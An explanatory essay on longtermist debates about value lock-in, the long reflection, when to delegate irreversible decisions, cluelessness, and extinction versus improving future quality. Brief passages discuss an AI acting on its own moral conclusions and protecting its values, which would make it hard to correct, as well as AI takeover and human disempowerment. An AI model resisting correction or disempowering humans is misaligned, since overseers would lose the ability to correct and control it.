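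In the 2025 debate, MacAskill said that lasting influence usually works like billiards, with one decision affecting another. A decision about digital minds today might have no direct effect on the far future, but it could influence a later decision about them that becomes permanent. The early decision therefore has to last only until the later one is made, but it also has to influence that one in the intended direction.

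The most direct way to change what a lock-in preserves is to choose the values of the AI that enforces it. MacAskill distinguishes this from making AI accept human correction and from making it unable to do harm. He thinks it would be safer to give AI a good way of reasoning about morality than a finished list of moral views. An AI might notice and fix a slight flaw in its reasoning, but it would probably protect slightly flawed values.

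Companies have reasons to do the opposite, because they want products that behave predictably and avoid controversial opinions. An AI that acts on its own moral conclusions is also harder to correct if those conclusions are wrong, so good values and human control may conflict.

Founders must also choose how an institution will make decisions. Researchers have long known of better voting systems than giving each voter one choice and electing whoever gets the most votes. Yet few major institutions have adopted them, partly because a new system would take power from people who benefit from the old one. If that pattern continues, a world government could keep the rules it starts with for far longer than their merits justify.

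### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

The lock-in paradox could arise in practice if a world assembly passed a law that no constitution may last more than 20 years. If the law itself expired after 20 years, a later assembly could adopt a permanent constitution instead of renewing it. If the law never expired, the assembly would have made one rule permanent to stop anyone from making other rules permanent.

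The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes it as a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before anyone locks in values or settles the stars. The reason, as Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, is that later generations may disagree with us and will probably understand more than we do, so we shouldn't impose our values on them.

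Someone would have to keep the peace during those centuries and stop anyone from leaving early. Hanson warns in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a body with this much power might end up fixing values itself. The risk adds up over time, so a body with a 1 in 500 chance each year of making itself a permanent ruler would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 500 years. To keep the total risk over that period below 10 percent, the yearly chance would have to be under about 1 in 4,700.

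Hanson also doubts that the reflection would achieve much, because he thinks expert deliberation has had little influence on how values have changed. He suspects that many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He exempts MacAskill from this criticism, and grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

MacAskill replies that doing nothing wouldn't keep the future open either. Cultures that grow fastest or fight best would spread and could eliminate their rivals, whether or not their values were good. He suggests milder restraints, such as an international norm against any one country becoming too populous, similar to antitrust laws. He also wants more political experimentation and strong protection for free speech.

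More recently, he has written about a broader goal he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that would be. In the collected essays from Forethought, he describes a society where many moral views could flourish, the risk of catastrophe would be low, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is only one possible version of viatopia.

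These replies work best if the restraints can be narrow. The enforcers of a ban on launching starships would have much less power than a government that also decided which arguments people may hear. Several countries could enforce the ban together, so that none could easily use it to establish a dictatorship. But a ban on everything capable of causing a permanent change might need very extensive surveillance, and then Hanson's warning would apply in full.

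### When to decide and when to leave it to successors

The usual case for waiting is that people can still take an irreversible step later if they don't take it now (summarised in MichaelA (2023), *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*). But the people who decide later may be successors with different values. A simple model shows when this difference matters.

Each generation can make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next, which will know more about the facts but have slightly different values. A decision is a point on a scale, and a generation's loss is the square of the distance between that point and the one it would have chosen with full knowledge. For the first generation, the expected loss is the uncertainty about the facts that remains when the decision is made, plus the square of the distance that values have moved by then. Suppose the uncertainty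 starts at 100 and falls by 10 each generation, while values move 2 units in the same direction. The first generation's expected loss is then 100 if it decides itself, 94 if the second generation decides, and 96 if the third does, so it does best by leaving the decision to the second.

| Who decides | Loss from ignorance | Loss from changed values | Founders' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 | 0 | 100 |
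| Children | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Grandchildren | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Great-grandchildren | 70 | 36 | 106 |

The founders would most like their children to decide. But if the final deadline falls in the great-grandchildren's time, the children would rather leave the decision to the great-grandchildren, for a loss of 70 + 16 = 86 instead of 90. The grandchildren would also pass it on, for a loss of 74 instead of 80. The founders foresee this and decide at once, because their loss is 100 if they decide now and 106 if they wait. Both they and their children would have been happier if the children had decided, but the founders cannot make them do it.

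The result depends on the kind of drift. If values moved 2 units in a random direction each generation, the expected loss from changed values would rise by only 4 each time. Learning would still remove 10, so waiting would always be better. Deciding early makes sense when people are learning slowly, when values are moving steadily in one direction, or when a group with very different aims is about to take power.

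However, the model counts every change in values as a loss to the founders. Founders who hoped their descendants would become wiser should count some of those changes as gains, and a long reflection is meant to produce such gains. They should also worry that their own generation's values could be the ones that have gone wrong.

*Delegating Irreversible Policy Decisions with Preference Heterogeneity* (Houlden 2023) studies a similar game in which policymakers with different preferences take turns in power. Those with extreme enough preferences act immediately, and the threshold for acting becomes less extreme as the game goes on. Policymakers tend to act more readily than is best for society. Penalties can make this worse because they deter moderates more than extremists, who have the most to gain. For example, if the world punished anyone who tried to write a permanent constitution, fanatics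 might be the only people still willing to try.

Limits on what anyone can do may work better than punishments. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* models officials with biased beliefs whose actions might cross an unknown tipping point, and finds that capping early actions can improve welfare. A cap on the number of interstellar probes would apply the same idea, but someone would have to be able to enforce it even against fanatics.

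### Which lock-in would be better?

An action can have large and lasting effects while nobody knows whether they will be good. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It differs from knowing that the odds are exactly even, because then a little evidence would be enough to favor one option. Suppose someone can say only that constitution A has a 40 to 60 percent chance of being better than constitution B. Evidence that raises both figures by two points changes the range to 42 to 62 percent, which still gives them no clear reason to campaign for A.

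Pursuing a goal that seems good can have bad effects. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that promoting democracy could lead to a great loss if democratic governments then settled space immediately. MacAskill acknowledges that some of his proposals for stopping one country from dominating the world could intensify an arms race. He also reports that many people who work on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering have concluded that they are clueless about how to do it.

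Even people willing to give an exact probability should reduce their estimate of what they can achieve to account for the chance of doing harm. An effort that is equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm has an expected value of zero. If the chance of doing good is 55 percent and the chance of doing equal harm is 45 percent, the expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain, and at 51 percent and 49 percent it is a fiftieth.

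MacAskill's main reply is that opposing AI takeover for the sake of the far future already requires this kind of judgement. One might answer that human futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI futures, so only the comparison between human and AI futures is clear. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill responds that human futures that are equally easy to imagine probably still vary enormously in value.

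This is a good argument against treating AI takeover as a special case, but it doesn't show that either judgement is justified. People can also oppose a takeover because it would harm those alive today, without having any view about the next billion years.

Some outcomes seem easier to compare than others, such as an open society and a dictatorship. Improving how people make decisions may also require fewer judgements than promoting a particular outcome. But it still requires confidence that better debate leads to better values, and that whoever protects the debate won't take it over.

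### Extinction and the time of perils

Preventing extinction seems to avoid most of these problems. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, calls extinction a clear lock-in event and doubts that people can predictably affect much else over trillions of years. Mogensen argued similarly in the 2025 debate that attempts to change values or institutions are far more vulnerable to wash-out without a lock-in event.

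But although extinction is permanent, humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. If the risk is the same every century, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

The case for an enormous benefit therefore depends on what Mogensen and others call the time of perils, a period of high risk followed by one in which the risk stays extremely low. Suppose the risk is 10 percent this century and 1 in 100,000 in every later century. If we survive this century, the expected future is about 100,000 centuries long, so removing this century's risk adds about 10,000 centuries in expectation.

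Human survival can become permanent only if something lowers the risk of extinction and keeps it low. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, notes that people who expect this usually point to space settlement, since no single disaster could easily reach every colony. If that protects human life, it might protect ideas and social structures in the same way. Millwood accepts that someone could reasonably believe survival will become permanent while values keep changing, but they need to explain the difference. For example, they could argue that a colony can abandon its founders' religion much more easily than it can die out.

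### Replacement civilisations

Preventing human extinction also does less good if another species or aliens would have taken humanity's place. MacAskill's guesses imply at most about a one in four chance that this part of the cosmos would otherwise stay empty. If the chance is one in four and the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth 75 percent less than it first seems.

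More generally, if the average replacement would be worth r times as much as human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth 1 − 0.75r times the value of that civilisation. Its worth is about 63 percent of that value if replacements are half as good, and zero if they are a third better. So even the case for preventing extinction depends on a comparison between inhabited futures. The comparison is fairly undemanding, though, since replacements would have to be considerably better than us to make our survival worthless.

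Mogensen thinks the chance that another civilisation would evolve on Earth to replace ours may be much lower than MacAskill supposes. A new civilisation would need both intelligent animals and a culture that accumulates knowledge and technology over generations, and evolution may rarely produce such a culture. If the chance of a replacement from Earth were only 5 percent, and aliens still had even odds of arriving, the region would stay empty in about 48 percent of cases instead of 25 percent. Mogensen therefore suggests that an engineered pandemic may be the most important route to the extinction of intelligent life from Earth.

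AI changes the calculation because it could replace humanity immediately. MacAskill also thinks that if AI disempowered humans, the species would more likely than not survive past 2100, perhaps with a probability of 80 percent or more. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the Solar System's resources, so only a few AI systems would need to care slightly about doing it. Tristan Katz replied in the discussion of Hutchinson's post that there are quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Whether humans would survive matters a great deal to people now alive, but it has much less effect on whether the stars will be inhabited.

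### Should longtermists change their priorities?

The 2025 debate was about whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

Some of the disagreement comes from the participants' definitions. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would die out this century at much less than 1 percent, counting AI as a survivor. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, didn't count AI systems because he thought they would probably not matter morally. Without a global moratorium, he put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90 percent.

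In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that some event by 2100 will prevent Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He wrote that cluelessness lowers the second estimate, but not enough to change his conclusion.

The two figures measure different kinds of loss. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is the same expected loss as a 50 percent chance of losing 2 percent. To compare the figures, we also need to know how much the more likely events would change the future and how much anyone could influence those events.

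MacAskill argues more broadly that there is more room to improve the future than to make survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding both extinction and an AI takeover, but the future it then gets is only 10 percent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of that future from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

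But nobody can solve either problem completely. If the same fractional progress is more than 36 times as hard to make on quality as on survival, survival is still the better cause. MacAskill regards this doubt about what people can achieve as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

He also expects fewer people to work on quality than on survival, because ordinary people already want to avoid dying. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small safety decisions applies to a risk this large, but few people seem likely to spend much on deciding how to use distant galaxies.

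Priorities may already have shifted among people concerned with AI safety. MacAskill surveyed people at a meeting in February 2026, and they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first out of nine, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth and space governance last. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative. He estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on concentration of power.

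Hutchinson found some good reasons for the shift. AI had turned out to understand human wishes better than many had feared, and it was advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans to control it. But Hutchinson also suspected that some longtermists were following fashion, or emphasising concentration of power because outsiders found it more believable than extinction.

The commenter OscarD proposed the first missions to other galaxies as a likely lock-in event. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake them. For example, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. One that left 500 years later at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive almost 500 years earlier. Early launches would therefore lock in little unless spacecraft had nearly stopped improving, though Hutchinson acknowledged that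 a large speed-up in technological progress could make a difference.

Hutchinson became inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight, but remained unsure how to compare the two. People often don't have to choose between them. A pause in AI development would give the world longer to prepare for both misaligned AI and a human dictatorship, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose either danger early. The choice is harder for someone deciding between a career in pandemic defence and one in preventing AI-assisted coups.
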